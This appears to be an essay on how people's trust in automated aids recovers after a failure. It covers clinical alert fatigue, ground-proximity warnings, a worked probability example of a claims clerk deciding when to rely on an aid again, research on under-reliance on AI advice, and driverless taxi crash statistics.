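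In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to computer reminders and warnings. Clinicians were about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during the same visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of the reminders were repeats. But when the clinic introduced a new alert, the researchers found no evidence that clinicians became less responsive to it over time.

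These results fit better with alert fatigue that depends on the current number of alerts than with fatigue that builds up over months. If fatigue does depend on the current number, clinicians' responses could improve soon after a hospital removes repeated alerts. This is an inference, because the number of alerts clinicians received did not fall during the study.

Hospitals remove unhelpful warnings and may then report a lower override rate, but the rate can fall without any change in how people respond. Suppose that doctors see 80 minor warnings and 20 serious ones, and override 95 per cent of the minor ones and half of the serious ones. They override 86 of the 100 warnings. If the hospital switches off all the minor warnings, the override rate drops from 86 to 50 per cent, although the doctors still override half of the serious ones.

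In a real recovery, doctors would override fewer of the 20 serious warnings. The timing of that drop would help identify the cause. If it came on the first day, doctors had probably been overloaded, but if it came gradually, as they saw that the remaining warnings were worth reading, they were probably starting to believe the warnings again.

### Ground-proximity warnings

Ground-proximity warnings might seem ideal for studying how trust recovers. The systems warn pilots when they are flying towards the ground, and airlines began to adopt them widely in the 1970s. Early versions relied mainly on the aircraft's height above the ground directly below, so they could give false alarms over harmless changes in terrain and little notice of a steep mountain ahead. From the 1990s, enhanced versions also compared the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain.

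No published study appears to compare how quickly pilots responded before and after this redesign. A fall in crashes would not show that pilots responded faster, because the new system also warns earlier. A pilot who takes five seconds to believe a warning has a much better chance of avoiding a crash with a minute's notice than with fifteen seconds'. Airlines may also have changed their training, for example by telling pilots to climb at once and look for the cause afterwards. Pilots could then respond faster without trusting the warning any more than before.

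Even a measured improvement across all pilots might not mean that anyone had regained trust. If one pilot in ten retires each year and is replaced, only about 35 per cent of the original pilots are still flying after ten years. The new pilots never used the old system, so its false alarms didn't make them distrustful. Average response times could therefore return to normal even if the pilots who remembered the false alarms kept hesitating until they retired.

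## Is lasting distrust sensible caution or a costly mistake?

Avoiding a system after it fails is a mistake only if the system would have improved the result. Suppose two insurance clerks each stop using an aid that judges whether claims are valid. One clerk's aid has developed a lasting fault, so she is right to stop. The other clerk's aid made one unlucky error and is still better at the job than he is, so his work gets worse. Just after the failure, both clerks may be unable to tell whether the fault is lasting.

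### The case for caution

The main reason to avoid a system after it fails is that the fault that caused the failure may still be there. Faulty systems fail more often than sound ones, so a user who sees a failure should think a fault more likely than before. How much more likely depends on how often sound systems fail and how common lasting faults are, and most users know neither. A user who believes that sound systems never fail will treat any failure as proof of a fault.

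Some errors are also far worse than others, which average accuracy doesn't show. People seem to take more care when more is at stake. In Ebinger and colleagues' simulator, drivers took over more often and watched the road more in rain than in sunshine. But the car also drifted towards the lane markings in the rain, so the drivers may have been reacting to its driving as well as to the danger. Severe errors count against a system only if they are worse than the errors a person would make instead, and rain is dangerous for human drivers too.

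Caution also does little harm if people can watch a system they doubt without depending on it. The clerk can decide each claim herself and then glance at the aid's answer. Other systems are harder to watch. A driver learns nothing about how well lane-keeping works while it is switched off, and supervising it while it is on takes effort. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the monotony can wear down drivers' attention.

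If the clerk can easily check how the aid is doing, she has reason to stop relying on it for a while, but not to stop checking it. She should go back to it when the results are good.

### The case against staying away

Parasuraman and Riley introduced much of the vocabulary for this problem in 1997, including the term "disuse", and named false alarms as a common cause. They held designers largely responsible because designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. They added that managers and designers can also provoke disuse by automating a job without considering how this will affect people's performance. A user's distrust can therefore be understandable and still lead to worse results.

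The simplest argument for returning to an automated aid after a failure is that it still outperforms the person using it. If the aid judges about 95 per cent of claims correctly and a clerk about 85 per cent, one error does not change that. However, both figures are averages, and the clerk may know things about a particular case that the aid does not. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who worked with an algorithm, found suggestive evidence that students did better because of what advisers contributed at their own discretion. It also cites research in which people with such information often misjudged when to overrule an algorithm.

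The failure may also be consistent with the system's known error rate. An aid that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one error in 20 claims. A clerk who knew and accepted this rate when she started learns little about the aid from one mistake. But few users know the rate, and the maker may have measured it on easier claims than hers.

Finally, people who stop using a system don't see it improve, or find out that it was never as bad as it looked. Because of this hot stove effect, more than a quarter of users in the invoice example gave up a good aid within three uses and never went back. However, people can learn about improvements from colleagues or the maker, and they lose nothing by avoiding a system that was bad and has stayed bad.

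### Working out when to return

None of these arguments settles the matter without numbers. Suppose the clerk is right about 85 per cent of claims on her own. The aid is right 95 per cent of the time if it is sound and 60 per cent if it has a lasting fault, and all errors cost the same. If p is the chance of a fault, the aid's expected reliability is:

0.95 − 0.35p

This equals the clerk's own 0.85 when p is 0.10/0.35, or 29 per cent. She should work alone if she thinks the chance of a fault is higher than that, and use the aid otherwise.

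Suppose she puts the chance of a fault at 60 per cent after the failure. She is right to stop relying on the aid, because she can expect it to be correct only 74 per cent of the time. She then watches its answers and learns whether they were correct. A faulty aid is correct 60 per cent of the time and a sound one 95 per cent, so each correct answer multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63.

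| Correct answers since the failure | Chance of a fault | Expected reliability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 74% | Work alone |
| 1 | 49% | 78% | Work alone |
| 2 | 37% | 82% | Work alone |
| 3 | 27% | 85.4% | Use the aid, just |
| 5 | 13% | 90% | Use the aid |

She should therefore start relying on the aid again after three correct answers in a row. A faulty aid would also get three in a row right 22 per cent of the time, so she will sometimes return to it too soon. But if the aid then fails again, the chance that it is faulty rises to 75 per cent, and she should stop using it.

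Even a strong suspicion would not delay her return for long. She would need seven correct answers in a row if she were 90 per cent sure of a fault, and 12 if she were 99 per cent sure. As long as she keeps seeing results, months of distrust in a working aid are hard to justify.

The same calculation shows that it is reasonable to react more strongly to a failure than to a success. An error is eight times as likely from the faulty aid as from the sound one, so it takes four or five correct answers to offset one error. The operators in Manzey and colleagues' study needed about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, so they look too cautious by that standard. But they might have assumed different error rates, and the rarer a sound aid's errors are, the more each error should count.

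The frequency of faults matters just as much. The clerk's figure of 60 per cent is right if she put the chance of a fault at about 16 per cent before the failure. If she had put it below 5 per cent, one error would not have been enough reason to stop.

The example assumes a severe fault. If a fault lowered the aid's reliability only to 80 per cent, she would need many more claims to detect it, but she would also lose less by missing it. She should then avoid the aid only if the chance of a fault exceeded 67 per cent, so at a 60 per cent chance she should keep using it.

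It also assumes that she learns the truth about each claim. If she doesn't, she can compare the aid's answers with her own. If the questions are yes-or-no and her errors are unrelated to the aid's, she would agree with a sound aid on about 82 per cent of claims and with a faulty one on 57 per cent. Agreement is weaker evidence than a confirmed correct answer, so she would typically need about two and a half times as many claims to reach the same confidence.

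### When the aid's errors cost more

The answer changes quickly if an error by the aid costs more than an error by the clerk.

| Cost of an aid error, compared with a human one | Avoid the aid if the chance of a fault exceeds | Correct answers in a row needed, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 29% | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 14% | 5 |
| Twice | 7% | 7 |
| 10 times | Avoid it even if it is sound | No number is enough |

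If each of the aid's errors does ten times as much harm as a human error, the sound aid's five errors in 100 claims do as much harm as 50 human errors, while the clerk makes only 15. At that ratio, the aid would have to be right more than 98.5 per cent of the time to be worth using. The sound aid breaks even when its errors are three times as harmful as the clerk's. Above that, she is right to avoid it permanently, but not because of the failure, since she should never have used it.

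People who defend their distrust by saying that the aid's errors do more harm than a person's need to explain why. A wrongly rejected claim normally harms the customer equally, whoever rejected it. The aid's error might be worse if colleagues assume that the computer is right and don't catch it. It might also be less serious, for example if the mistake is so odd that anyone would notice it.

The clerk can often use the aid without relying on it fully, by checking its answers where an error would be expensive. She might accept its answers on small claims and read the large ones herself. This works as long as checking takes much less time than doing the whole job.

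### What too little trust costs

Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier studies and estimated that an aid must be about 70 per cent reliable to help. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that this figure is an average over very different studies and needs more testing before anyone applies it to a particular task.

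For example, the clerk does better alone, even though the doubtful aid's expected reliability of 74 per cent is above the threshold. Someone who is right only 60 per cent of the time, or is too busy to give the task full attention, might gain from the same aid.

Wickens and Colcombe note that people may also continue to depend on an aid that is right less than about 75 per cent of the time, even when they would do better to ignore it. But people tend to depend too little on highly reliable automation. They do better with it than without it, but not as well as if they had followed it every time.

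In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), people used an aid whose reliability moved in steps between 80 and 95 per cent. Those whose trust followed its reliability more closely were hardly any better at the task or at detecting the aid's failures.

The clerk's threshold may explain the result, because a misjudgment does harm only when it leads to the wrong choice. If she thinks a sound aid is right 86 per cent of the time, she underrates it by nine points but still uses it and loses nothing. If she thinks it is right 84 per cent, she works alone and loses ten correct answers in every hundred claims. If Merritt and colleagues' participants would have been right less than 80 per cent of the time on their own, the aid was worth following at every step, and tracking its exact reliability had little practical value. The generally weak link between trust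 and use could also explain the result.

A lasting loss of trust after a failure may be harmless. If a driver's trust in her car settles at 5 out of 7 instead of 6, she loses nothing as long as she uses the car as she did before.

Experiments that measure behaviour directly often find that people make too little use of good aids. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people did a yes-or-no detection task with an aid that also stated how certain it was. The aid's sensitivity was d′ = 3, which is about 93 per cent accuracy for an unbiased aid. The researchers compared how well each person performed with the aid against models of how two sources of information can be combined. Performance was close to what the least efficient models predicted, while pairs of people combined their judgements much more efficiently. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated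 Baggage Screening Task* found similarly poor use of a 93 per cent reliable aid when people searched X-ray images for knives.

Even people who trust an aid can lose accuracy by overruling it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people had help from a simulated face-recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. Those who trusted it improved more than those who didn't, but both groups were still less accurate than the system alone. People who trusted the system more, relative to their confidence in themselves, tended to achieve more of the possible improvement, although the correlation was moderate (0.32).

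Being fairly good at spotting an AI's errors may not prevent this loss. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, a user who rejected 40 per cent of the wrong advice and 20 per cent of the correct advice would gain at most 10 correct answers and lose 15 in every 100 judgements, because correct advice is three times as common as wrong advice.

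Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and its specifications. When the two assessments agreed, people followed the advice more, although the AI was no more likely to be right. They did not get better at spotting its errors. Following the AI more can still raise accuracy when the AI outperforms its users, but it would be harmful with a worse AI.

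Rejecting correct advice, which Raees and Papangelis call under-reliance, is not always a bigger problem than following wrong advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams missed 3.9 per cent of their opportunities to be helped by an AI, and the AI misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they had first been right. These percentages have different bases, so they don't show which error lost the teams more points. The balance also varied with skill, with one strong team using the AI too little and one weak team following it too much.

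*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a better balance among people reviewing legal cases in which the defendant had not responded. They followed some of an AI assistant's wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from the correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. People and the assistant together generally did better than either alone. This is unusual. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

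Checking can be a reasonable alternative to both trust and avoidance, but some people keep checking even with experience. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, had 41 students keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while an aid warned of people in surveillance photographs. Students had to leave the joystick display to check the photographs. The aid was right in 80 of 100 trials, and students received feedback after each one. By the last 25 trials, about 15 students still almost never acted on an alarm without checking it, and about as many almost always acted without checking.

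As students followed more alarms without checking them, their average joystick score rose from 156 to 202 points per 25 trials, and their detection score stayed close to 100. Some of that gain probably came from practice. Three in ten alarms were false, so the students who kept checking were not clearly wrong.

These experiments show that people often make too little use of good aids, whatever the cause. None of them followed people after a single failure to measure what they lost by distrusting the aid. A failure could add to the losses from underuse, but nobody has measured by how much.

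### After an update

Suppose the maker updates the clerk's aid after it fails. She doesn't know what changed, but thinks the update had an even chance of removing any fault and a 5 per cent chance of introducing one just as serious. Her estimate of the chance of a fault drops from 60 to 32 per cent. That is still slightly too high for her to use the aid again, but one correct answer from the new version would lower it to 23 per cent. The update therefore reduces the number of correct answers she needs from three to one.

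The same uncertainty should make satisfied users slightly more careful. Someone who estimated a 2 per cent chance of a fault before the update should raise that estimate to about 6 per cent afterwards, because some of what they knew about the old version no longer applies.

It therefore makes little sense to distrust a product indefinitely because of what an old version did. But an update is a better reason to test the product again than to start relying on it untested, especially if the maker doesn't explain what it fixed.

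### When the failure has a pattern

A failure can also reveal a whole class of errors. Suppose the aid misread a handwritten claim. It is right about only half of handwritten claims, which make up a tenth of the total, but it is always right about typed ones. Its overall accuracy is still 95 per cent, so the failure was within its known error rate.

The clerk should permanently stop using the automation for handwritten claims and keep using it for the rest. If she judges 85 per cent of handwritten claims correctly, the combined accuracy is 98.5 per cent, higher than she or the automation could achieve alone. Lasting distrust is correct here, provided that it is limited to handwritten claims.

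The rule about three correct answers would mislead her here, because the aid's success with typed claims doesn't show how well it reads handwriting. She would have to see about 30 ordinary claims to get three handwritten ones, and the aid would probably get at least one of those wrong.

It is hard to recognise the class from one example. The claim might have been handwritten, unusually large and from abroad, and any of these could have caused the error. Until she knows which, she has good reason to be cautious with all three kinds of claim. This caution is useful only if she keeps looking at the aid's answers, because otherwise she can't narrow down the cause.

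### One alarming ride

Imagine a woman whose driverless taxi brakes hard in the middle of a junction for no reason she can see. Nobody is hurt, but she never takes one again.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. By the company's own analysis, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for average human drivers in the same areas. Waymo acknowledges that no perfect comparison is possible. For example, it had to raise the human figure to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.

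An outside study supports the main result. IIHS examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, using Waymo's mileage figures, and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes and 68 per cent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police. The second figure varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS also warns that the US reporting system is not good enough to monitor safety continuously as these services expand.

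Compared with this record, one frightening trip is very weak evidence about how safe the cars are on average. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a single incident. The rider could still have learned something that an average doesn't show, such as a problem with one junction or with last week's software. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, so it wouldn't apply to her trip if the car had braked on one.

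How much safety she gives up also depends on how she travels instead. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted, so if she is careful and sober, she gives up less safety by driving herself than the 82 per cent figure implies. If she takes the train, the comparison with human drivers does not apply.

If she concludes that driverless taxis are more dangerous than ordinary ones, she is probably wrong. But she may avoid them simply because she finds the rides unpleasant. If she would have travelled 500 miles a year in them, switching to average human drivers would expose her to one extra injury crash about every 650 years, at Waymo's rates. A risk that small could easily matter less to her than being frightened on every trip.

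### One user and all users together

The added risk to each rider is small, but if a million riders made the same choice, there would be about 1,550 more injury crashes a year. This assumes that they replaced the trips with average human driving and that Waymo's crash rates held as it expanded. Some of the harm would fall on people who had no say in that choice. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars have avoided, about a fifth would have involved pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists.

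Users also lose information when others stop using an aid. Suppose 1,000 clerks use the same aid, and after a failure they all think there is a 60 per cent chance that it is faulty. If one clerk relied on it for three more claims, she could expect to lose about a third of a correct answer. If the aid turned out to work properly, the clerks together would gain 10,000 correct answers for every hundred claims each handled. But each clerk would prefer a colleague to take the risk, and if they all wait, nobody learns whether the aid works. Their employer could solve this by testing the aid on old claims and publishing the results.

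More use is not always better for the group, however, because everyone who uses the same aid shares its faults. At a 29 per cent chance of a fault, the clerks' expected gains and losses are equal, but if the aid is faulty, every clerk would make 25 extra errors per hundred claims at the same time, which could overwhelm the office that handles appeals. Their employer might therefore reasonably want stronger evidence than a single clerk would need, and might keep a few clerks working by hand for comparison.
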